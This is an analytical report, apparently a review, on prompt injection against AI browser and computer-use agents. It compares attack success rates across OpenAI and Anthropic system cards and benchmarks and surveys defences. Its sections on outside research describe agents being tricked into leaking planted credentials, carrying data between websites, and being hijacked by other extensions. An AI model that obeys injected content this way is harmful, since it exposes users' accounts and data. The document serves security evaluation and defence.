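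Sol scored between 97.5% and 99.9% on the system card's vision test, which checks whether the model produces forbidden content in response to a harmful combination of text and image. This measures resistance to jailbreaks rather than to prompt injection.

The gap matters because Chen and colleagues' adaptive image attack often worked on GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's image training may have made the newer model more resistant, but the published results do not show whether it did. A direct test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the image tasks and one without, on images that neither was trained on. It would also measure how often each copy finished the user's task.

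OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, that it ran new rounds of automated red-teaming and that the model resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results concern jailbreaks, so they also leave the question about images open.

### The same attacker in training and testing

The design's biggest weakness is that GPT-Red supplies the attacks for both training and testing. New scenarios prevent GPT-5.6 from passing by memorising particular tasks, but it may still have learned patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks. If GPT-Red never tries a certain technique, GPT-5.6 gets no practice against it and automated testing does not reveal the weakness. Training GPT-Red against several defenders makes such gaps less likely but cannot rule them out. GPT-Red also began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so attacker and defender may have some of the same gaps.

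Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published for a benchmark of indirect injections. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The two rates are almost the same, which gives some reason for concern because OpenAI's own exercise showed steady improvement from one release to the next.

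The ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models also reversed. Luna had the lowest attack success rate against GPT-Red but the highest on the outside benchmark, at 43.9%, with Terra at 30.4%. The smaller models may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack about as well as Sol did, but been less able to apply that training to other attacks. The two tests also differ in their scenarios and in how they count success, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

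Single attempts on this benchmark succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, close to the 3.77% in OpenAI's exercise. A persistent attacker may therefore succeed much more often in that exercise too.

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's exercise because the company does not share GPT-Red. This is a reasonable precaution, since others could use the model to attack real agents. OpenAI could still let an independent evaluator run GPT-Red under supervision, or test GPT-5.6 with an attacker that was not used in its training. The second option would be more informative, because a repeat with GPT-Red would check OpenAI's results but still miss the attacks that GPT-Red cannot find.

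OpenAI also says it checked for over-refusal and found no loss of ordinary ability. That fits the design, which rewards defenders for finishing the user's task, but the announcement gives no figures.

The exercise also left out the safeguards around the released model. This is the right choice for measuring the effect of training, because a filter could hide a weakness in the model, but the researchers say it makes the success rate higher than it would be in a real attack. GPT-Red's trial runs and detailed feedback also raise the rate, while its limit of one message per attack lowers it. The 4% is therefore not an estimate of how often a real attack would succeed, and the researchers write that robustness "remains far from solved".

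## Success rates before and after hardening in released agents

A released agent combines a trained model with safeguards such as classifiers, permissions and confirmation prompts. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 without its deployment safeguards. Developers often publish one attack success rate from before they added a protection and a lower one from afterwards. To interpret the difference, a reader has to know whether the developer changed the model, the safeguards or the test. Often more than one changed.

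### Operator

Operator, one of the agents tested in RedTeamCUA, used a web browser by looking at screenshots, so injected instructions reached the model as images. OpenAI compiled 31 scenarios for its *Operator System Card* (2025) in which a program could check whether the agent had followed an injected instruction. With no mitigations, attacks succeeded 62% of the time. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced the rate to 47%, and the final model's rate was 23%.

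Prompting alone reduced the success rate from 62% to 47%. The card explains the rest of the reduction only by saying that OpenAI made the model more robust. Training probably accounts for much of it, but the published figures do not show how much.

OpenAI chose the scenarios because older versions of the model had failed on them, so the test mainly measures how far OpenAI had fixed known weaknesses. The rate also counts trivial and serious failures equally. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one truly concerning.

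The 23% doesn't include the effect of a separate monitor, which paused Operator when it suspected an injection on the screen. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens (0.34%). If false alarms were independent, a task with 40 screens would have about a 13% chance of at least one needless pause. After one red-teaming session revealed new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day, which is faster than developers can usually retrain a model. However, the 99% may partly reflect attacks that OpenAI had just adjusted the monitor to catch.

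### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) reports a similar pair of figures for a browser extension. In 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before the company added new mitigations and 11.2% afterwards. The mitigations it describes are a revised system prompt, a block on certain kinds of website (such as financial services), and early classifiers for suspicious instructions. These are all safeguards, so the drop is not evidence about the effect of training.

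The text calls 23.6% the rate without mitigations, but the chart's caption describes that version as having "only previous safety mitigations". The "before" figure may therefore not come from an unprotected model.

Anthropic also tested four kinds of browser-specific attack, such as text in a tab's title or in hidden form fields. These attacks mostly use text rather than images. The new mitigations reduced their success rate from 35.7% to 0%, but Anthropic does not give the number of cases. The 35.7% rate would fit 5 successes in 14 cases. If there were only 14 cases, seeing no successes after the mitigations would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as 19%.

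### Separating the model from its safeguards

In November 2025 Anthropic tested four models in the extension, each under three conditions. The attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the success rate among attacks the model encountered.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
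| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Each row shows the effect of the safeguards, because the model stays the same. The improved safeguards cut the success rate by 86% for Sonnet 4.5 and by more than 80% for Opus 4.5. The old safeguards had cut it by only 22% and 5%, respectively.

In the "model alone" column, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same rate, so Anthropic's changes between them brought no measurable benefit on this test. Opus 4.5's rate was 42% lower than Sonnet 4.5's, but they are different classes of model, so training on attacks may explain only part of the gap. With the improved safeguards, the gap shrinks to half a percentage point. Each rate is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

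The separation is imperfect because the safeguards adjust the model's behaviour when a classifier detects an attack, so their effect depends partly on how well the model responds.

The same generation of safeguards did much worse in a later test with stronger attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) reports results for Opus 4.5 against attacks from professional red-teamers. Attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards from November 2025. The safeguards therefore stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with more than four-fifths in the old test. Anthropic had also changed the grader and turned on extended thinking, but it did so for both new rates, so these changes are unlikely to explain why the rates are so close.

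Anthropic retired the old test because no attack in it succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without safeguards. On the new test, 3.8% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.5 on the new test so the two models could be compared, whereas developers often don't test older models when they replace a benchmark.

### Computer use in the 2026 system cards

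A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The tables below draw on Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Opus 5 (whose card also covers Opus 4.8), and Fable 5.1 (September 2026). Rates are for models using extended thinking unless marked otherwise. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

In the computer-use test, the models worked directly with what was on the screen. The adaptive attacker Shade had 200 attempts per scenario. For Opus 4.8 and later models, the safeguards were probes, which scan tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

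| Model | Card | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | – | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
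| Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is large, but the test is too small to rank the best models. In 2,800 attempts, attackers succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, but the two successes were in different scenarios and the five were all in one. Because attackers broke one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such scenarios they could break extends to about 34%.

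The probes did little in the computer-use tests, where attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in one more scenario with probes than without. In Anthropic's coding tests, which use text, probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. Probes may work better on text than on screenshots, although they also cut the rate against Sonnet 5 without thinking from 4.86% to 1.04% in computer use.

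A good result in one setting is also weak evidence of a good result in another. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while attackers eventually achieved most of the computer-use goals.

### Browser use and the report of zero successes

The browser tests mixed attacks in screenshots with attacks in page text and gave the attacker ten attempts per scenario. For Opus 4.8 and later models, the safeguard was auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

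| Model | Scenarios | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 389 | 0.29% | 8 | – | 3 (without thinking) |
| Opus 4.8 | 129 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Opus 5 | 129 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 110 | 6.04% | 18 | 0.09% | 1 |
| Opus 5 | 110 | 2.09% | 7 | 0% | 0 |
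| Fable 5.1 | 110 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, as The Decoder reported, but only with auto mode on. Without safeguards, they succeeded in 11 scenarios (8.5%) with extended thinking and 15 (11.6%) without it. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs probes, so the rates without safeguards describe the model alone and not anything a customer would use.

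The attacks also did not adapt to the models in the table. Anthropic calls the test adaptive in its card for Opus 5, but its card for Fable 5.1 says that the attacks in the 110-scenario version came from testing Opus 4.7 and that Anthropic then applied them to newer models. If Anthropic built the larger version the same way, the zero shows that attacks developed against an older model failed to get past Opus 5 and both layers of auto mode, but not what an attacker could achieve by practising against the complete system.

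On a help page for users of the Chrome extension, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8, which closely matches the one success in 1,290 attempts with auto mode on. In the same test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the model without safeguards, so users who switch to another configuration cannot assume that the lower rate still applies.

### Gray Swan's benchmark

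Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks from its public competitions, so "within 15 attempts" means that the attacker tries up to 15 existing attacks rather than revising one after each failure. The scenarios cover tool use, coding and computer use. Both versions of the test ran the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Version of the benchmark | Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
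|---|---|---|---|
| 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 4.6 is missing because Anthropic was still using an older Gray Swan benchmark when it released that model. Its models were scoring near the maximum on that benchmark, which it later retired. *The Decoder's Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* illustrates how different the older test was, reporting that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

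The widely reported 2.0% for Opus 5 matches the card, but the same model's rate on the enlarged benchmark was 4.8%. Fable 5.1's rate on the enlarged benchmark was 1.0%, almost four-fifths lower. Comparing that 1.0% with the earlier 2.0% would wrongly suggest that the rate had only halved.

The 1.0% combines results from different settings. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Most of the remaining weakness was in computer use, which matters for vision-language models because it is the part of the test that involves screens. The evidence is thin, since Anthropic counts only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

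### When the test changes

The attack success rate in the browser test rose from 0.29% for Opus 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Much of that rise probably comes from the switch to a new test with different scenarios and attacks by professional red-teamers. If those attacks were also developed against Opus 4.7, they would have been more likely to succeed against Opus 4.8, its immediate successor. There is no result for Opus 4.6 on the new test, so a real decline in resistance remains possible.

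Changing the set-up can affect attack success rates as much as changing the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Without injection safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, and 6.04% succeeded against Fable 5 in the 110 browser scenarios. The cards do not explain the gap.

Gray Swan also found that its runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking. The correction raised Opus 5's published attack success rate in computer use without thinking from 0.39% to 3.57%, and the number of broken scenarios from one to four.

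The coding tests, which concern text, give the clearest example of an attack success rate that changed although the model did not. In Opus 5's own card, attacks succeeded 0.56% of the time with thinking enabled. In the later card, the rate was 2.68% against the same kind of attacker, after Anthropic began to include cases in which another model answered. A stronger version of the attacker then succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and broke all 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this attacker highly permissive because Gray Swan had trained it on the test scenarios, but the result shows that the 0.56% rate was a poor guide to how the model would perform against a better-prepared attacker.

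### Fallback to an older model

Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology. When one of them blocks a request, an older model may answer instead, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. An agent's work can therefore pass to a model that is easier to hijack.

In the browser test without injection safeguards, 29 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, 20 of them after the attempt fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that only 11% of attempts fell back this way. That works out to a success rate of about 17% for attempts that went to Opus 4.8 and under 1% for those that Fable 5.1 handled throughout. The only attack that got past auto mode in this test targeted Fable 5, and it also succeeded after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

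In the coding test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The 9.26% success rate published for Fable 5.1 therefore mostly reflects Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the 369 requests it answered itself, but the classifiers did not assign requests at random, so those requests may have contained easier attacks.

Fallback made almost no difference on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the attack success rate was 0.06% with fallback to the older models and 0.07% with Fable 5.1 alone. A buyer still needs results for the whole system, including the models it falls back to. This also applies to the newer Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports that when safeguards intervened in the model's capability tests, Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the biology tasks.

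In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports prompt-injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the model is "more resistant". In the card, Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions, which a buyer would want to examine before relying on the announcement.

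### What training can take credit for

None of these figures isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the cards never compare copies of one model trained with and without attacks.

The best indirect evidence that red-teaming helps is the fall in attack success rate from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5 on the same browser test, before any safeguards. Anthropic says it adds each attack that succeeds against a current model to a library, which informs the training of later models. One would expect this to improve resistance, but Opus 5 also differs from Opus 4.5 in its general training and abilities, and the test used different thinking settings for the two models.

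Sonnet 5's results make general ability a less convincing explanation. In the 110 browser scenarios without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.28% of attempts against Sonnet 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1, although Sonnet is a less capable class of model. The browser attacks came from tests on an Opus model and may transfer less well to Sonnet. But with thinking on, Sonnet 5 also did best against the stronger coding attacker, with an attack success rate of 19.47%. Something in its training probably made it more resistant, but the cards contain no explanation.

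It is also unclear how new the test attacks were to the models. Anthropic states that the browser environments never appeared in training, so the models could not have memorised the scenarios, though they may have seen similar techniques. Anthropic does not say the same about the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, and developers had received attacks on their own models after the earlier public competition.

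The effect of safeguards is much easier to establish. Auto mode reduced the success rate of attempts against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08% with no change to the model. If a developer published only the second figure, readers might think training had made the model almost immune.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

These problems are visible in Anthropic's figures because the company publishes so many of them. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 models:

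| | Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings with a published injection test | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Connectors, which link the model to other services | None |
| Attacks | Gray Swan's benchmark, an adaptive attacker and an internal browser test | Known attacks | – |
| Results for repeated attempts | Yes | No, a single score | No |

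In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's. OpenAI's card also gave less detail on injection than the January 2025 Operator card, which reported results for the prompt, the model and the monitor, and the number of false alarms. OpenAI has since published much more about GPT-5.6, but still no separate rate for images.

Google's most informative figures come from its research paper on Gemini 2.5, not from a model card. The paper gives more detail about training than Anthropic's cards do, but it covers only text, and Google has since replaced the model.

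A model may resist attacks well even if its developer has published no results. On the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These figures appear in Anthropic's card, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the other companies' models may have had extra safeguards. A buyer who read only each company's own documents would find a 31.5% failure rate for Opus 4.8 and no rate for Gemini, and could easily mistake the missing figure for a better one.

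## Why some attacks still succeed, and what limits the damage

None of the models in Anthropic's 2026 system cards resisted every attack without safeguards. Several researchers argue that training alone can never achieve this, for three reasons:

- A model receives instructions and data through the same input.
- Training covers a finite set of attacks.
- Attackers can adapt to whatever the model has learned.

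*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a strict version of this argument. It proves that a model cannot prevent every prompt injection if it represents trusted and untrusted tokens in the same way and nothing enforces a separation between them. Such a model cannot reliably tell where a token came from, and untrusted tokens affect what it does. Finite training also cannot guarantee that the model will treat every possible wording of an instruction alike.

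The paper compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls a program. Developers spent decades adding layers of protection against overflows, but contained them properly only with programming languages that manage memory safely.

### One input for instructions and data

Current vision-language models fit this description. Even Flamingo keeps image vectors out of the text sequence but still lets them influence the text tokens, so a separate channel for pictures is not enough to prevent these attacks. The model would have to read the words in a picture without letting them change its task.

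*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the solution to SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. SQL's grammar lets a database distinguish commands from data, but ordinary language has no such grammar. According to the paper, neither prompting nor fine-tuning has reliably taught models to make the distinction, so developers must enforce it outside the model.

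That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the failure of current methods does not show that every future method will fail. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also says that role labels and warnings do not create a hard boundary, but it lists designs, still being researched, that might. One would mark parts of the input as data that the model can read but never follow as instructions, and another would track each token's source as the model processes it.

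Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would need some way to determine when instructions in an image should be followed, as with the photographed to-do list. It would also let through a false total on a receipt, because the total is data.

### A finite set of attacks

Attackers can write an instruction in far more ways than any training set can include, and images add to them. If an attacker can choose from 20 languages, 1,000 phrasings, 50 typefaces and 100 page layouts, one instruction has 100 million versions. A training set of 10,000 attacks would cover at most 0.01% of them.

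However, a model can learn to resist attacks that were absent from its training. SecPO training used only injected text, but the resulting model resisted every attack in a test with instructions written in images. Low coverage prevents a developer from guaranteeing that a model is safe, but the model may still resist some attacks outside its training.

A model may also fail to apply what it learns to other kinds of attack. Sansoterra and colleagues' text-only training helped their smaller model resist two kinds of image attack but not mirrored text, and only testing could have shown them which attacks it would cover.

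### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attackers broke most of the text defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, including some that fixed attacks had never beaten. But these attackers had advantages that outsiders often lack. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know exactly which system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Developers can adapt as well. OpenAI aims to make attacks harder and more expensive by retraining its browser agent on newly discovered ones. Attackers still have one advantage in timing, as a reader noted in a comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. A model's weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version, so an attack that works on the model will keep working until then unless a safeguard stops it.

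### Whether a low success rate is enough

These arguments rule out a guarantee for current models, but they do not show how often attacks succeed. People use email even though spam filters miss some fraudulent messages, because the filters catch most of them and other checks limit the losses. An agent could likewise be worth using if its defenses stop most attacks and other checks limit the damage from the rest.

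How low the attack success rate must be depends on what the agent can do. The NCSC describes prompt injection as a residual risk that organisations must manage through careful design, and warns that, at worst, an attack is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. An NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk", after improved safeguards had reduced the rate for attacks on its browser extension to between 1.4% and 2.4%, depending on the model.

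In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expected to keep reducing the risk but said the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. In July 2026, however, The Decoder wrote that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers, because no attack had succeeded in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios, though it noted that this result required auto mode.

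Results from two other models also support the optimistic view. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, even though attacks on Mythos 5 without safeguards had succeeded in 71 of the same 129 scenarios.

The chance that an attack gets past both of auto mode's layers, the probes and the action classifier, is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses).

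If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of attacks will get through. The rate will be higher if the attacks that the first layer misses are also harder for the second to catch. Anthropic designed the layers to fail independently, but it does not publish a miss rate for each layer in the browser test, so a buyer cannot check whether they do.

The browser test covered only known attacks, which probably came from work on an older model, so it does not show that prompt injection is solved. Its result also does not extend to computer use, where attackers still succeeded in one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 with probes switched on.

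OpenAI and The Decoder could both be right, because OpenAI was describing every attack people might invent and The Decoder was describing one set of tests. Schneier took a middle position on 31 July 2026, writing that prevention is "impossible in the general case" but that defenders are getting much better at blocking attacks in specific cases. A reader objected that the paper behind the first claim concerned jailbreaks, and that other architectures might avoid the problem. The objection is reasonable, since even the proof about shared representations applies only to models without an enforced separation. For the models people use now, Schneier's description fits the evidence better than "solved" does.

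### What researchers found in released browsers

Outside researchers also found weaknesses in the browsers and extensions through which people use these models. Some involved the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. For example, a malicious page in one tab cannot read a bank statement in another. But an AI agent that can see both pages might pass the statement's contents to the malicious page.

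Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven AI browsers in January and February. In four, the agent could read content from another website embedded in the page, and the researchers used this to steal test data through ChatGPT Atlas. They found that the same kind of theft would be possible in the other three if a prompt injection succeeded, but they did not carry one out.

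Also in June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) described tests by the security company LayerX. A malicious web page led six AI agents to treat the situation as a game in which the normal rules did not apply, and all six handed over login details that the researchers had planted.

In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold Security had found a flaw in Claude for Chrome. Another extension in the same browser could start one of the assistant's built-in tasks by faking a request from the user. Some of these tasks read the user's email, documents and calendar.

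| Finding | Products affected | Vendors' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can carry data between websites (Roesner and Kohlbrenner) | ChatGPT Atlas, with a working attack; Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet, with the conditions for one | Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings; OpenAI declined the report; Anthropic and Firefox did not reply |
| A false setting makes agents drop their rules (LayerX) | ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension | OpenAI fixed the problem; Perplexity closed the report without acting; Anthropic's fix failed, according to LayerX; the other three did not respond |
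| Another extension can start built-in tasks (Manifold) | Claude for Chrome | Anthropic closed the report, saying that an earlier one already covered the underlying problem; no fix by 14 July |

Perplexity's response to the university's findings is unclear. The researchers' paper says the company had not replied, while the university's article says the company declined the report. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers had not given it a complete prompt-injection attack.

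The university's and LayerX's attacks used web page content, which some agents may have read from screenshots, and Manifold's needed no injected text. Because none of the three findings involved an attack hidden in an image, they provide little evidence of how well the models resist visual prompt injection. However, an attacker who succeeded through an image could exploit the same access.

The findings also show that attacks are possible, but LayerX did not measure how often they succeed. It sent its reports to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, so its results do not describe Opus 5 or other models released since.

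Manifold classifies its finding as indirect prompt injection, but the assistant was carrying out a task that Anthropic had written. The flaw was in the extension and could be exploited with Opus, Sonnet or Fable, so training the model would not have removed it. Under the default permission setting, the user still had to approve the task, and Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10. In a mode that lets Claude act without asking, the task ran silently and the rating rose to 9.6.

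Callahan reports that in August the company Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks through web pages on Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge, and that some vendors declined to issue a fix. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described how a malicious extension could manipulate Claude in Chrome and the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

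### What a 1% success rate can cost

Suppose a company's agents visit 10,000 hostile pages in a year, and each page has an independent 1% chance of hijacking the agent. The company would expect 100 successful attacks on average, and the actual number would usually fall between 80 and 120.

The cost of those 100 attacks depends on what the agents can do. Let N be the number of hostile pages, p the attack success rate, s the share of hijacked actions that someone stops in time, and h the average harm from each of the rest. The expected harm is

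H = N × p × (1 − s) × h.

The amounts in the table are invented, but the attack success rate is the same in every row.

| What the agent can do | Hijacked | Stopped in time | Average harm from each of the rest | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send emails and make payments freely | 100 | 0 | £1,000 | £100,000 |
| Send emails and make payments after a user approves them | 100 | 80 | £1,000 | £20,000 |
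| Read public pages without logging in | 100 | 0 | £5 | £500 |

Better training might cut the attack success rate to 0.1%. An agent with full access would then cause £10,000 of harm, still 20 times as much as the restricted agent causes at a 1% success rate. But the restricted agent does less for its users and could not, for example, pay a bill.

The attacks may not succeed or fail independently. All 10,000 pages might carry copies of one attack, and an attack that works once may work almost every time. In an extreme case, 1% of attack designs always succeed and the rest never do. The company would then have a 99% chance of no hijacked agents and a 1% chance of 10,000. The expected number is still 100, but in the bad case agents with full access would cause £10 million of harm, compared with £50,000 for agents that only read public pages. A real attacker would also test several designs and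 use the one that worked.

These limits are still needed even when a test finds no successful attacks. Zero successes in 129 independent scenarios would be compatible with up to about 230 successes on 10,000 similar pages.

### Detecting attacks in images

Some safeguards try to catch an attack before the model acts on it. For example, Anthropic's classifiers check untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive page elements. The company does not publish a separate detection rate for images, so the available figures come from research on simpler detectors.

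*MIRAGE* tested whether a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could tell genuine phone screenshots from those with injected content. The model caught 652 of 1,111 attacks (58.7%) but also flagged 35 of 96 clean screenshots (36.5%). Results varied widely between apps. On Spotify, it flagged 74% of attacks and 70% of clean screens, so an alarm barely helped distinguish the two. On Amazon, it raised no false alarms but caught only 44% of attacks. The detector was a general-purpose model with a short prompt, and one trained for the task might do much better.

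*SnapGuard* describes a detector built for web agents. It looks for unusual patterns in a screenshot's pixels and for text that urges the agent to act. For the pixel check, the designers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α in advance. They calculate a score φ(x) for many harmless screenshots, where a low score is suspicious, and set the threshold τ so that

P(φ(x) < τ | x is harmless) = α.

Even when α is low, errors add up over a long task, as they do with Operator's monitor. The real error rate could also differ from α on websites unlike those the designers used to set the threshold.

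Another approach is to extract the text from an image and check it separately. Chen and colleagues tried this against their own image attack. GPT-5 Mini extracted the text, and the main model then received it together with the image and the user's request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
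| Extracted text, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning to ignore instructions that appear only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, with the user's request repeated | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Every version helped, but the benefit depended on the model. The warning cut the attack success rate to 3% for Opus 4.7, while GPT-5.5 still followed the injection almost a third of the time. For all three models, removing suspected injections was less effective than leaving the text in and repeating the user's request. A developer would therefore need to test each combination of model and defence.

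These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on text, repeating the user's request did little to stop an adaptive attacker. Extracting text requires an extra model call for each image and does not help against adversarial perturbations that contain no words.

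Image filtering slightly blurs, compresses or resizes a picture before the model processes it, which can disrupt the precise pixel changes that some attacks rely on. Filters weakened Yang and colleagues' attack but did not stop it completely. Stronger filtering can also remove details the user needs, such as the small print on a receipt.

### Confirmation and restricted access

Other safeguards limit what happens after an attack misleads the model. They work the same way whether the instruction arrived as text, as writing in a picture or as altered pixels, because they control the agent's actions rather than its input. This is an advantage for vision-language models, whose resistance to injected images is less well measured.

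Confirmation prompts ask the user before the agent does something consequential, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Operator's checks stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in RedTeamCUA's tests of complete tasks, assuming an attentive user. LayerX recommends also asking before an agent reads data from a logged-in account, and says this would have stopped its own attack.

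However, ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* relays researchers' warning that people can get used to granting permission without reading the details. None of these sources measured how quickly this happens. A developer can reduce the problem by asking only about actions that are hard to undo, since users who are often asked to approve trivial steps learn to click through without reading.

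Restricting access does not rely on the user's attention in the same way. OpenAI recommends using its browser agent without logging in to accounts when possible, and otherwise logging in only to the sites the task requires. It also advises giving the agent a specific task, because a broad request, such as handling all of a user's email, leaves more room for malicious content to influence the agent.

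Browsers can enforce some limits automatically. Google's design for Chrome restricts the agent to websites related to the user's task, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that it is unclear how the browser decides which sites are related. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing AI browsers often moved data between websites in ways that break the same-origin policy, even when nobody was attacking them. They built SOPGuard, which enforces the policy on the agent, and added it to an open-source browser. They report that it blocked these transfers effectively, kept the agent useful and slowed it only slightly. SOPGuard controls the flow of data between sites, so developers still need other ways to limit the agent's actions within a single site, such as deleting emails.

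Restricting agents makes them less useful. In the University of Washington's tests, browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, but the least risky one, Firefox's AI Mode, could also do the least. The university says there is not yet a clear way to fix the problems its researchers found while keeping everything the browsers can do.

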